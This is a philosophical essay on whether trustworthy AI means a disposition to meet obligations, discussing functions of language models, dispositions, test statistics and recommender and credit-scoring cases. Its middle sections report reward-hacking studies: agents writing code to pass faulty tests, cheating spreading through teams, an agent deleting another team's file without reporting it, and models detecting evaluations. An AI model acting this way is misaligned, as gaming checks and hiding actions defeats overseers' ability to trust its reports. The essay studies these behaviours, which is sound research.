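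The last derivation comes from virtue ethics. On one version, people ought to exercise their core capacities because doing so is part of living well. A GPS might similarly live well by navigating. Choi thinks Simion and Kelp cannot use this argument, because they have already rejected virtue-based accounts as too human-centred for AI.

In their reply, Kelp and Simion say that a thing with a function ought to fulfil it when working normally in normal conditions, but not in all circumstances. A GPS that nobody ever installs guides no one, but it breaks no obligation because it is not in normal conditions. A GPS in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but is not running, so it breaks no obligation either.

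They do not discuss the engineered woman, and their reply does not answer her case. Suppose she is rested and healthy, sitting in a working car with a map. Conditions are normal, but she may still refuse to navigate. The qualification limits when an obligation applies, whereas Choi asked why there should be one at all.

Kelp and Simion could add that a person, unlike an artefact such as a GPS, can reject the purpose for which somebody made her, so her maker's intentions do not settle what she ought to do. This would explain why the woman has no obligation, but it would not show that the GPS has one, because something that cannot reject a purpose may also be unable to owe anybody anything.

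A more promising reply compares the GPS with the woman's ability to navigate rather than with the woman herself. If this ability keeps sending her left when she needs to go right, it is malfunctioning, just as a faulty GPS is. That seems true even though she has no duty to use the ability. But the reply works only if the "ought" that applies to the GPS is not a duty.

### Two meanings of "ought"

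The word "ought" can express a standard for working properly or a duty. A kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils. One that doesn't is defective, and its owner may complain to the shop. A borrower ought to repay a loan. One who fails to do so without a good excuse is open to blame, and the lender has a complaint against the borrower personally.

Kelp and Simion's definition of trustworthy AI refers to a system's obligations, which sound like duties, but their reply to Choi is about what ought to be the case. It ought to be the case that hearts pump blood, but it does not follow that a heart has a duty to anyone.

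This distinction differs from the one between moral and non-moral obligations. Simion and Kelp are right that obligations need not be moral, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about commitments. But the professional thief from the previous section can decide whether to honour his contract, and his partners can hold him to it. His obligation is therefore a duty, though not a moral one, while the kettle's obligation is neither moral nor a duty.

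*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that norms cannot govern AI systems based on optimisation, even when the systems behave as the norms require. It compares them to a courtroom recording, which may contain the same words as a witness's testimony although only the witness is subject to the norms of testifying. It adds that the systems' behaviour stops matching the norms in unfamiliar situations, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict. That is weaker evidence, because people also break norms under pressure. The comparison is useful even to someone who doubts the general claim about optimisation, because it shows that a recording can meet or fall short of a standard of accuracy without having a duty to be accurate.

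A duty that involves an AI system may fall on someone other than the system. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that designers of AI companions must either make sure that the interaction can sustain the expectations the companions encourage in users, or not cultivate those expectations. This obligation arises from the design, so the provider has it whatever one concludes about the AI's status. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer of a tumour detector would be responsible if it missed common tumours.

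The disposition account is therefore easiest to defend for AI systems if their "obligations" are standards for working well. On this reading, the account still separates trustworthiness from mere predictability, because the detector that crashes at every common tumour is predictable but fails to meet the standard for tumour detectors.

This account makes the connection with trust between people looser. If John had promised to bring sandwiches, his colleague would have had a complaint against him, but when a detector falls below its standard, the complaint is against whoever made, sold or chose to use it. Kelp and Simion hold that functional norms warrant normative expectations of AI systems, but the expectation that a kettle will switch itself off does not seem to be the kind that a promise creates. "Trustworthy" may then have two related senses, one for people and one for artefacts.

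### What a language model is for

Even a standard for working well requires a function, and general-purpose language models do not have an obvious one. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller datasets, for instance to make it better at following instructions. People then use the model to write software, translate letters or ask about a rash.

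Much of the recent work on the functions of language models is about whether their internal states represent the world, but it also bears on trustworthiness. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) looks for a model's tasks in the process that stabilised its dispositions. Pretraining corrects the model when its prediction differs from the actual next token (a word or part of a word), so a false continuation goes uncorrected if it matches the text. Many developers then train the model further using human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide the training. Because people mark down false or unhelpful answers, Williams concludes that the model can acquire the task of giving true and appropriate ones.

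Williams illustrates the difference with an invented case. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody has retrained the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. This correctly predicts what most people still write, but it is the wrong answer to the factual question.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that one model can have both the proximate function of predicting the next token and the ultimate function of producing true statements, which it fulfils by predicting tokens. They argue that a prompt can also create a temporary function. If a user gives a model several colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code of another colour, success depends on what that colour is really like. This function lasts only as long as the task.

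Whether an AI system has the function of telling the truth is open to dispute, however. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs and not towards the world. If the people giving feedback hadn't heard about Kraków, they would have rewarded "Warsaw". This worry is weaker where a computer checks the results, as when developers train a model to write code that must pass tests.

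It is also doubtful whether training creates etiological functions in Simion and Kelp's sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which settings that reduce prediction error persist much as useful traits do in nature. The main difference it notes is that mutations are random, while training adjusts a model to reduce its errors. But Simion and Kelp also require that the effect benefited someone and that this benefit helps explain why the kind still exists. Correcting a prediction during pretraining does not by itself benefit anyone.

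The commercial history of language models fits the definition better. Companies continue to make them partly because customers found earlier ones worth paying for. But customers pay for many things, including code, translations and companionship, so a general-purpose model may have dozens of etiological functions, and these aren't necessarily all good for users. Simion and Kelp's rule ranks etiological norms above design norms, but it doesn't rank etiological norms against each other.

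One could return to the designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the designers of a language model intend it to produce true sentences that are relevant to particular queries. But for Simion and Kelp, a thing functions properly by design when it works in the way its designer intended, and nobody planned the inner workings of a trained network in detail. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that an artefact can malfunction relative to an intention while still operating according to its actual structure. If training rewards long-term planning and the system operates where resources are scarce, it may start acquiring resources although no designer specified this as a goal. The paper denies that this is a malfunction, but a company that wanted only an office assistant would probably consider it one.

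*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training consisted of predicting tokens. The parts of a system get their functions from what they contribute to the whole, whether or not anyone understands them. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because of tiny mineral plates. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function.

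The candidates give different verdicts on the answer "Warsaw":

| Source of the function | What the model is for | Is "Warsaw" a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting what people write | Yes |
| Human feedback, if it selects for truth | Giving true answers | No |
| Human feedback, if it selects for what people believe | Matching human beliefs | Yes |
| Commercial success | Doing whatever customers pay for | Depends on the customers |
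| Deployment to answer factual questions | Answering factual questions | No |

Deployment functions would also solve the problem of the flawed detector without appealing to history. Doctors use the detector to find tumours, so it fails if it misses the common ones, whatever its designers planned. This would have been true even of the first detector ever built.

But a system can acquire functions from use very easily. A fraudster who uses a language model to write scam letters would give it the function of writing them, and a model that refused would fail to fulfil that function. Simion and Kelp could accept that the model is untrustworthy at writing scam letters, since this is no great criticism of it. But the refusal should not count against the model's overall trustworthiness, so they would need a rule for when the purposes of designers and deployers override those of users. The rule would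 matter least where the deployment is specific. A clinic that installs a language model to draft discharge letters has given it a fairly definite job, but the same model on somebody's phone may have no function more definite than doing what its owner wants at the time.

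## What a disposition is and how anyone could know it

On the disposition account, once a system's purpose is clear, its trustworthiness depends on how strongly it is disposed to fulfil that purpose. Hospitals and companies usually know only how the system has performed so far. A tumour detector that has handled 2,000 scans without a mistake has an excellent record, but its disposition also includes how it would handle scans it has never received, including kinds that may never turn up.

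### More than a record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions notes that an object seems to need no particular actual behaviour to have a disposition. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Two objects can therefore behave alike and still differ in their dispositions. Suppose two tumour detectors have the same perfect record, but one would fail on images from a new make of scanner. If the hospital never buys that scanner, nobody will see the difference, but the other detector is still better disposed to find tumours.

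In *Disposiciones traicioneras*, the Spanish translation of his paper "Finkish Dispositions", the philosopher David Lewis (2012) rejects the simple definition of a disposition as what a thing would do in certain circumstances. On that definition, a fragile thing is one that would break if struck, and an irascible man is one who would get angry if provoked. Lewis's counterexample, which *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* retells, is a fragile glass protected by a sorcerer, who is ready to remove its fragility as soon as anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it disappears in just the circumstances that would normally bring it out.

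A masked disposition stays in place while something stops it from showing. A glass in bubble wrap survives a fall but is still fragile. Similarly, if a company filters out a language model's dangerous answers before they reach users, the model is still disposed to write them. Removing a loophole likewise stops an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code, to complete a task) from using it, but does not remove the agent's tendency to use loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of agents that use software tools, found that simple changes to the agents' surroundings cut their exploitation of loopholes by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 88 per cent, without making them worse at their tasks.

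Whether the filter makes the system more trustworthy depends on whether it counts as part of the system. If it does, the system is disposed to give safe answers even though the model inside it is not. A clinic that buys only the model gets a system without that disposition.

Other dispositions, which philosophers call extrinsic, seem to depend on an object's surroundings. When a homeowner changes the front door lock, for example, the old key seems to lose its power to open the door, although the key itself has not changed. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, denies that there are such dispositions, partly because an object intuitively keeps its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. On a view like Park's, the key is still disposed to open locks of a certain shape, and the owner has removed the only such lock. The key no longer opens the door on either view,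 but the views have different implications for whether moving an AI system to a new workplace can change its dispositions or only the conditions in which it displays them.

### What clean trials establish

Since nobody can observe everything a system would do, testers have to infer its disposition from a sample. The arithmetic is simplest when the sample contains no failures. Suppose a detector fails on a proportion *p* of scans and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

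(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A detector that failed on 1 per cent of scans would get through 300 without a mistake only about one time in twenty, so a clean run supports "under 1 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular detector fails less than 1 per cent of the time, because that chance also depends on how good such detectors usually are. Supporting "under 0.1 per cent" with the same confidence takes 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

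The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers notice every failure. Three hundred scans from ten patients are not 300 independent trials, because a detector that finds a tumour in one image will probably find it in the next. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating by AI models and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some instances.

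Above all, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never exploited loopholes in standard tasks did so more often in harder versions. Models can also show signs of detecting that they are being evaluated, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its alignment tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a perfect test record may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

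Examining whatever underlies the disposition would help. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a glass vase seems to be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. Someone who understood that structure well enough could tell that the vase was fragile without dropping it. The counterpart in a language model is its trained network. Researchers understand that network only in part, so for now they rely mostly on tests.

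### How often agents cheat

Some of the most relevant tests measure reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the way the work is checked. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes such a test for 20 models. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

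Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. The uncertainty is considerable, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and has full editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in the public tests.

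An average over scenarios doesn't show whether an agent's disposition to cheat is limited to certain situations. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, as would an agent that cheated on one run in 25 in every scenario. The first agent is completely dependable if its owner avoids one kind of situation, but the second could cheat in any of them. The company publishes results for each environment, and it would help a buyer to look at them.

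Even the best score may be less reassuring than it looks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent chances a day and cheated on 0.8 per cent of them, it would cheat at least once on more than half of days.

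A different test can give a very different rate for the same model. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent, the lowest of any model, so IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* calls it the most trustworthy. The figures of 4.1 and 11 per cent are compatible because the model faces different temptations in the two benchmarks, but neither figure is *the* strength of its disposition to do honest work.

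### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied how one model's behaviour changes with its surroundings. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and planned analysis of each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

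Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. In teams, each agent could open a file with its teammates' earlier code, which usually carried a label of "accepted" or "rejected". These are some of the results for that model, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
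| A team file with only honest work | 4% |
| A team file with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and labelled none of the work as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

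A run without cheating may prove little. In these networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the rate of cheating below 0.1 per cent. But the same model cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, so the low limit holds for that problem in those networks and hardly anywhere else.

### A weak disposition, a conditional one or a property of the group?

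The overall strength of gpt-5.6-luna's disposition to follow the rule depends on where people use the model, so no single number measures it and we can't simply call it weak. The model followed the rule 93 per cent of the time when working alone and 6 per cent of the time when it could see an accepted cheat. If one task in ten came with an accepted cheat, and the rest were like working alone, it would follow the rule on about 84 per cent of tasks. If half of them did, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

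It is more informative to say that the model has a conditional disposition to mostly follow the rule unless something suggests that breaking it is acceptable. The second row of the table supports this. Those agents had no teammates and had seen no cheat, yet one sentence about how acceptance worked raised cheating from 7 to 44 per cent. Vaid also looked inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it was treating cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for an explicit statement that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The intervals around these scores overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels.

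Permission is probably not the whole explanation, because a teammate's cheat also supplies a method. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without attributing it to anybody, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without the example. Some of the agents that had looked honest may not have known how to cheat, in which case their record is poor evidence that they were disposed to be honest.

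Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that an agent's other dispositions cannot mask its disposition to follow a rule, because at least some of them are fairly permanent and belong to the agent itself. They are discussing what it is for a person to follow a rule, but a similar argument would count against the claim that the model has a strong disposition to follow the rule, which the teammate's cheat merely masks. The tendency to copy approved work seems to be a lasting feature of gpt-5.6-luna. Unlike bubble wrap, which can be removed, it stays with the model in every team it joins. The argument is not conclusive, because philosophers disagree about whether something within an object can mask its own dispositions. But even if the cheat counted as a mask, it would excuse the model only if seeing a colleague's bad work were an unusual condition, like the sudden lockdown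 that keeps someone from lunch, and it is an ordinary condition for an agent whose job is to build on other agents' work.

Another result suggests that exposure temporarily changes the agent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty team file, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first file had also been empty. If the cheat had only masked a disposition to follow the rule, one would expect the disposition to reappear once the cheat was gone, though the cheat was not entirely gone because the first problem was still in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent without exposure. The change was therefore largely in the conversation and not in the underlying model.

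Vaid stresses that identical models behaved differently alone and with others, and concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. Cheating is partly a property of the group, because how far it spreads depends on who sees whose work and whether anybody objects. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given a record with one cheater, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after two warnings.

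But the group cannot fully explain the behavior, because different models responded differently to the same surroundings. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. The size of an epidemic similarly depends on both who meets whom in a population and how susceptible each person is. The results fit the view that each model has a conditional disposition and that the pattern of spread is a property of the group.

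Opus 5.5's perfect score is still compatible with some cheating. If the 84 cases were independent, the 3/*n* rule puts its rate of cheating in these conditions below about 3.6 per cent. In most of the experiments, though, the 84 cases were 14 problems attempted six times each. If all six attempts at a problem always turned out alike, there would be only 14 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 19 per cent. Vaid also reports that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Anthropic model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

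The disposition account can accommodate all this because it considers only suitable conditions and lets the context set the threshold. Gpt-5.6-luna might meet a modest threshold when programming alone but not when working in a team. Someone still has to decide whether teamwork counts as a suitable condition, which cannot be determined from a model's behaviour.

### Is reliability enough?

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that developers should make AI systems reliable and communicate how reliable they are, instead of trying to make them morally trustworthy. They take moral trustworthiness to mean doing the right thing for the right reasons, which they think no current AI system can do. Reliability, for them, means consistent competence, including success in relevant situations that have not arisen. Reliability in this sense is therefore also a disposition, and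 it is just as hard to establish from a system's record as a disposition to meet obligations.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. It scores each case up to 20 on how likely welfare services are to be involved in the long term. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and below it a human screener decides. The screener needs to follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They argue that giving the tool a moral sense would not help her do this. Even a perfectly moral person may be bad at predicting which children are at risk, and learning that the tool had scored a case at 15 out of fear rather than sadness would be of little use to her.

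Dorsch and Deroy propose adding a second number, a reliability score. A screener could then distinguish a case the tool scores at 18 with 80 per cent confidence from one it scores at 18 with 20 per cent. They cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which such scores helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI system.

The proposal is sensible, but the F1-score, which they suggest as a measure of a system's confidence, doesn't fit it. The F1-score combines two proportions from a whole set of test cases: the share of flagged cases that were real and the share of real cases that the system flagged. If these are 90 and 60 per cent, the F1-score is 0.72 for every family the tool assesses. A screener needs a confidence figure for the case in front of her. That figure should also be well calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the cases with 80 per cent confidence turn out as predicted.

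Dorsch and Deroy also want systems to explain their scores. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers, correct or not. People were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had something to check, such as a source. Lumbroso therefore asks that every important choice come with a condition that would have changed it. Dorsch and Deroy recommend something similar, where the tool might report, for example, that its confidence would fall to 20 per cent if the file did not mention a parent's recent drug charges. This statement describes a disposition, and a sceptical supervisor can test it by deleting the mention of the charges and running the case again.

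The argument that moral trustworthiness is unnecessary applies only to some AI systems. Dorsch and Deroy grant that trust among people has a distinct use, which is to let us rely on someone without evidence of their skill. Someone might let their partner cut their hair, although the partner has never cut anyone's, because a considerate person will at least be careful. Dorsch and Deroy think that this lack of evidence need not arise for the systems they have in mind, which developers train on data with known right answers. That may be true of a tumour detector, but an agent that writes software all day keeps meeting tasks that nobody has tested it on, which makes it much more like the partner who has never cut hair. A reliability score of 93 per cent from solo trials would have badly misled anyone who then put gpt-5.6-luna into a team.

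Such an agent doesn't necessarily need a conscience. Opus 5.5 did well in Vaid's experiments by reporting that it could not complete the task as specified. A general disposition to report problems and stay within the rules would cover many untested tasks, and testers can measure it without deciding whether the agent acts for moral reasons. This disposition is broader than reliability at any one task, but it is still the kind Simion and Kelp have in mind, provided that the agent is obliged to report problems.

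Dorsch and Deroy also recommend that people call a system trustworthy only when they mean something more than "reliable". The disposition account can meet this condition because it requires a system to be reliable at what it ought to do, whereas a reliability score can measure performance on any task. For example, the screening tool's score predicts whether welfare services will be involved with a family, not whether a child is in danger. And since a high enough score makes an investigation mandatory, some of the tool's predictions may come true partly because it made them.

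## Systems that do their job at the expense of the people who rely on them

A system can be very good at its job even when the job is bad for the people who use it, as with YouTube's recommender system. Critics of the disposition account think such cases show that it is flawed, because it bases a system's obligations on its functions regardless of whom those functions serve.

### Carter's dilemma

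Carter asks which functions create the obligations that matter for trustworthiness. If all of them do, the recommender is maximally trustworthy if it is perfect at keeping people watching, even when that means passing over a video closer to what a viewer has been watching. Carter finds this unacceptable because an account of trustworthy AI should distinguish trustworthy systems from systems like this one.

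The account could instead count only representational functions, that is, functions of getting something right about the world. A tumour detector has such a function, and so does FaceNet, a system that identifies faces in photographs. The recommender does not, so it would no longer qualify as trustworthy, but neither would most other AI systems. For example, Google DeepMind built AlphaCode to write programs that solve practical problems, and writing a useful program is not a matter of representing the world accurately. Another DeepMind system moves objects around in a simulated world, which is only partly a matter of representing that world correctly. Carter doubts that AlphaCode belongs in the same class as the recommender, but this version of the account would put both in the same class.

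Kelp and Simion agree that the restriction would be a mistake, and they let every function count. They are right. The restriction would exclude AlphaCode, and it would also admit a system that a casino might use to identify people with a gambling problem so that the casino can send them advertisements. That system's function is purely representational, and the system could be extremely accurate. The gambling system and the recommender are both a problem because their functions work against the people they deal with, and a function can do that whether or not it involves accuracy.

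### Who benefits from a credit score

The philosopher Rune Nyrup, who also wrote a commentary on Simion and Kelp's paper, diagnoses the problem in much this way. A knife's function serves the person holding it, so its user can usually trust a knife that works properly. Many digital systems, however, exist because they serve someone other than the user. Recommenders can hold people's attention by making them angry or gradually leading them to more extreme material, and platforms keep building them because they hold attention. Holding attention is therefore their function, whether we judge by the designers' intentions or by the history of that kind of system. Simion and Kelp could appeal to the history of tumour detectors to criticise a badly designed one, but the history of recommenders gives them no grounds to criticise a recommender for holding attention in these ways.

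Nyrup's other case is a system that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. To use invented numbers, suppose that 500 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority and that a lender can choose between two models.

| Correct predictions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,500 applicants) | 9,025 (95%) | 8,835 (93%) |
| Minority (500 applicants) | 350 (70%) | 450 (90%) |
| Everyone (10,000 applicants) | 9,375 (93.75%) | 9,285 (92.85%) |

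Model A makes 90 fewer mistakes in total than model B, so the lender should choose A if every mistake costs the lender the same. But A is wrong about 150 minority applicants and B about only 50, so a creditworthy minority applicant has much more to fear from A.

Nyrup points out that a model trained on accurate and representative data can still treat the patterns of a small group as noise, because fitting the majority closely raises its average accuracy more. Under some conditions, no model can become more accurate for the minority without becoming less accurate overall. If lenders keep using such models because they are accurate overall, then being accurate overall is the models' function. Model A performs this function better, so it seems to be the more trustworthy of the two.

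The ranking also depends on how many applicants belong to the minority. Model A is 2 percentage points more accurate than B for majority applicants and 20 points less accurate for minority applicants, so the models draw level when the minority makes up one eleventh of applicants, or about 9 per cent. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants belonged to the minority, A would be right 9,250 times and B 9,270 times. Model B would then rank as the more trustworthy, although neither model would treat any applicant differently from before. This is a strange result if the ranking is meant to show whether a model deserves an applicant's trust.

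The disposition account has a reply to the credit case that Kelp and Simion do not mention. Predicting whether minority applicants will repay is part of what a credit-scoring system ought to do, so one can count it as a separate task. With a threshold of 85 per cent for each group, model B passes both tasks and model A fails one. A minority applicant can then truly say that A is not trustworthy, while a lender who cares only about the total can truly say that it is. This reply makes trustworthiness depend heavily on context, as in the earlier example of the scans, but it shows that the credit case is less damaging to the account than the recommender case, because model A is bad at something it ought to do. Sparing viewers conspiracy theories is not part of the recommender's function, so dividing its tasks more finely will not reveal a failure.

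### Adding a missing obligation

One might argue that the recommender does break an obligation, because many designers intend their systems to avoid polarising people, and designers' intentions are a source of functions. Nyrup replies that this does not apply to recommenders whose designers have no such intention, and that it also ranks systems perversely. Suppose the designers of one recommender want it both to hold attention and to avoid polarisation, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The designers of another want it only to hold attention, which it does. The first fails at one of its functions and the second fails at none, so the second counts as more trustworthy. Nyrup thinks the first should rank higher, because any success in reducing polarisation should count in a system's favour.

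The argument is weaker if one compares the systems task by task. Suppose they hold attention equally well. The system with the better aims is slightly trustworthy at avoiding polarisation, and the other, which has no obligation to avoid it, is not trustworthy at that task at all. The perverse ranking appears only when someone rates the systems' trustworthiness without naming a task and counts only the obligations each system has.

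Even then, a comparison with people gives the ranking some support. A company that pledges to halve its emissions but cuts them by only 5 per cent has broken its word, while a rival that pledged nothing has not, although it pollutes more. Hawley holds that people can be untrustworthy by taking on more than they can deliver. Nyrup may therefore be mistaking a difference in how much good the systems do for a difference in how trustworthy they are. But a pledge has to be made to somebody, and designers may keep their aims private. If they never told viewers that they hoped to reduce polarisation, the partial failure has let no viewer down, and it is hard to see why it should count against the system.

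The history of AI systems might also supply the missing obligation, if unbiased systems still exist partly because people are more willing to use them. Nyrup doubts this, since bias and polarisation became widely recognised concerns only recently. He also thinks the reply is circular, because it would define trustworthiness by whatever makes people more likely to trust. Convincing users that it was unbiased might then count towards a system's trustworthiness, whatever the system actually did.

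The charge of circularity is not quite fair, because Simion and Kelp require that an effect benefited someone in the past, and merely seeming unbiased doesn't benefit the user. But they leave open who has to benefit. Their knife benefited the people who used it, whereas the recommender benefits the platform by holding viewers' attention. They could add that only benefits to the people who rely on a system count. The recommender's function would then be something like finding videos that viewers are glad to have watched, and showing them conspiracy theories would be a malfunction. However, a platform might keep its recommender even if viewers gained nothing from it. Simion and Kelp would then have to assign it a function that doesn't explain why it exists, and so give up the idea that made their functions historical.

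### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion keep their account and still hold that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching. To explain how a harmful system could also deserve the plain label "trustworthy AI", they compare it to a gang member. If his boss orders a killing, his readiness to carry it out swiftly helps make him a trustworthy gang member, even though the killing is abhorrent.

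The example is convincing because the phrase "gang member" leads us to look at him from the gang's side. His boss can trust him, but a shopkeeper who pays the gang for protection has no reason to. Similarly, the company that runs the recommender might reasonably call it trustworthy, but that gives a viewer no reason to agree.

The word "recommender" also matters. A gang's purposes define the role of "gang member", but recommending a film to somebody means suggesting that it is worth her time. A man who recommends films to his friends because a studio pays him is not a trustworthy recommender, even if he sells many tickets. Kelp and Simion could fairly answer that "recommender system" is only a technical label for software that selects videos. But then the label doesn't settle whether the viewers' interests belong to the role, which is the question in dispute.

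Kelp and Simion also say that moral norms govern what people do with the recommender. In their view, its tendency to promote conspiracy theories is a reason to use it cautiously, modify it or stop using it, but does not affect how trustworthy it is. This position is coherent, since people can agree that a rifle is dependable and that nobody should fire it.

Calling these systems trustworthy makes the word less useful. Simion and Kelp begin their paper with the worry that people will not get the full benefit of AI unless they trust it, and they say that rational trust requires trustworthiness. But someone who learned that a system was maximally trustworthy would still have to find out whether using it was a good idea. Nyrup adds that harmful recommenders and biased scoring systems are the very cases that lead people to call for trustworthy AI, so an account of trustworthy AI should exclude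 them.

The defence holds up better for a specific task. A viewer who trusts the recommender trusts it to suggest videos worth her time, not to keep her watching. The recommender has no obligation to suggest such videos, so the disposition account implies that it isn't trustworthy for this task and that she shouldn't trust it with it. This is good advice, but the reason is odd. A toaster has no obligation to suggest good videos either, so the account treats the two alike for this task. The viewer would say that the recommender, unlike the toaster, *ought* to suggest videos worth her time and doesn't.

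### Obligations from social roles

Nyrup tries to explain where that "ought" comes from. He agrees with Simion and Kelp that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but he derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice, not from its functions alone. Those norms take into account any changes the system brings about in the practice. He calls the view modest anthropocentrism because it gives AI systems obligations like those of people in similar roles, without requiring the systems to be conscious or morally responsible.

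Nyrup, following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, defines a social practice as a learned pattern of behaviour that lets people coordinate and hold each other to account through shared meanings. Medical diagnosis is an example. Telling a patient that their biopsy came back positive counts as a diagnosis only if the right kind of person does it in the right setting, and the diagnosis then gives the patient access to treatment. An AI system takes part in this practice if it makes diagnoses or helps people make them.

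The system doesn't have every obligation a doctor has, because the people around it can make up for what it lacks. Patients need explanations in order to consent to treatment and plan their lives. Doctors who still understand the patient's case can give those explanations, so the system ought to provide them only when the doctors have handed over so much of their thinking that they no longer understand it. Simion and Kelp hold that diagnostic systems don't have to explain themselves to patients. Nyrup's answer depends on whether the doctors still understand the case, which better explains why an explanation could matter more in one hospital than in another that uses the same system.

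The view also implies, plausibly, that credit model B is more trustworthy than A. A loan officer who misjudged 30 per cent of minority applicants and 5 per cent of everyone else would be doing her job badly, even if her overall accuracy was excellent, and a model in her role should meet a similar standard. But B's overall accuracy is less than one percentage point lower than A's. If it were ten points lower, lenders and applicants might disagree about which model was better, and Nyrup's sketch includes no rule for settling that disagreement.

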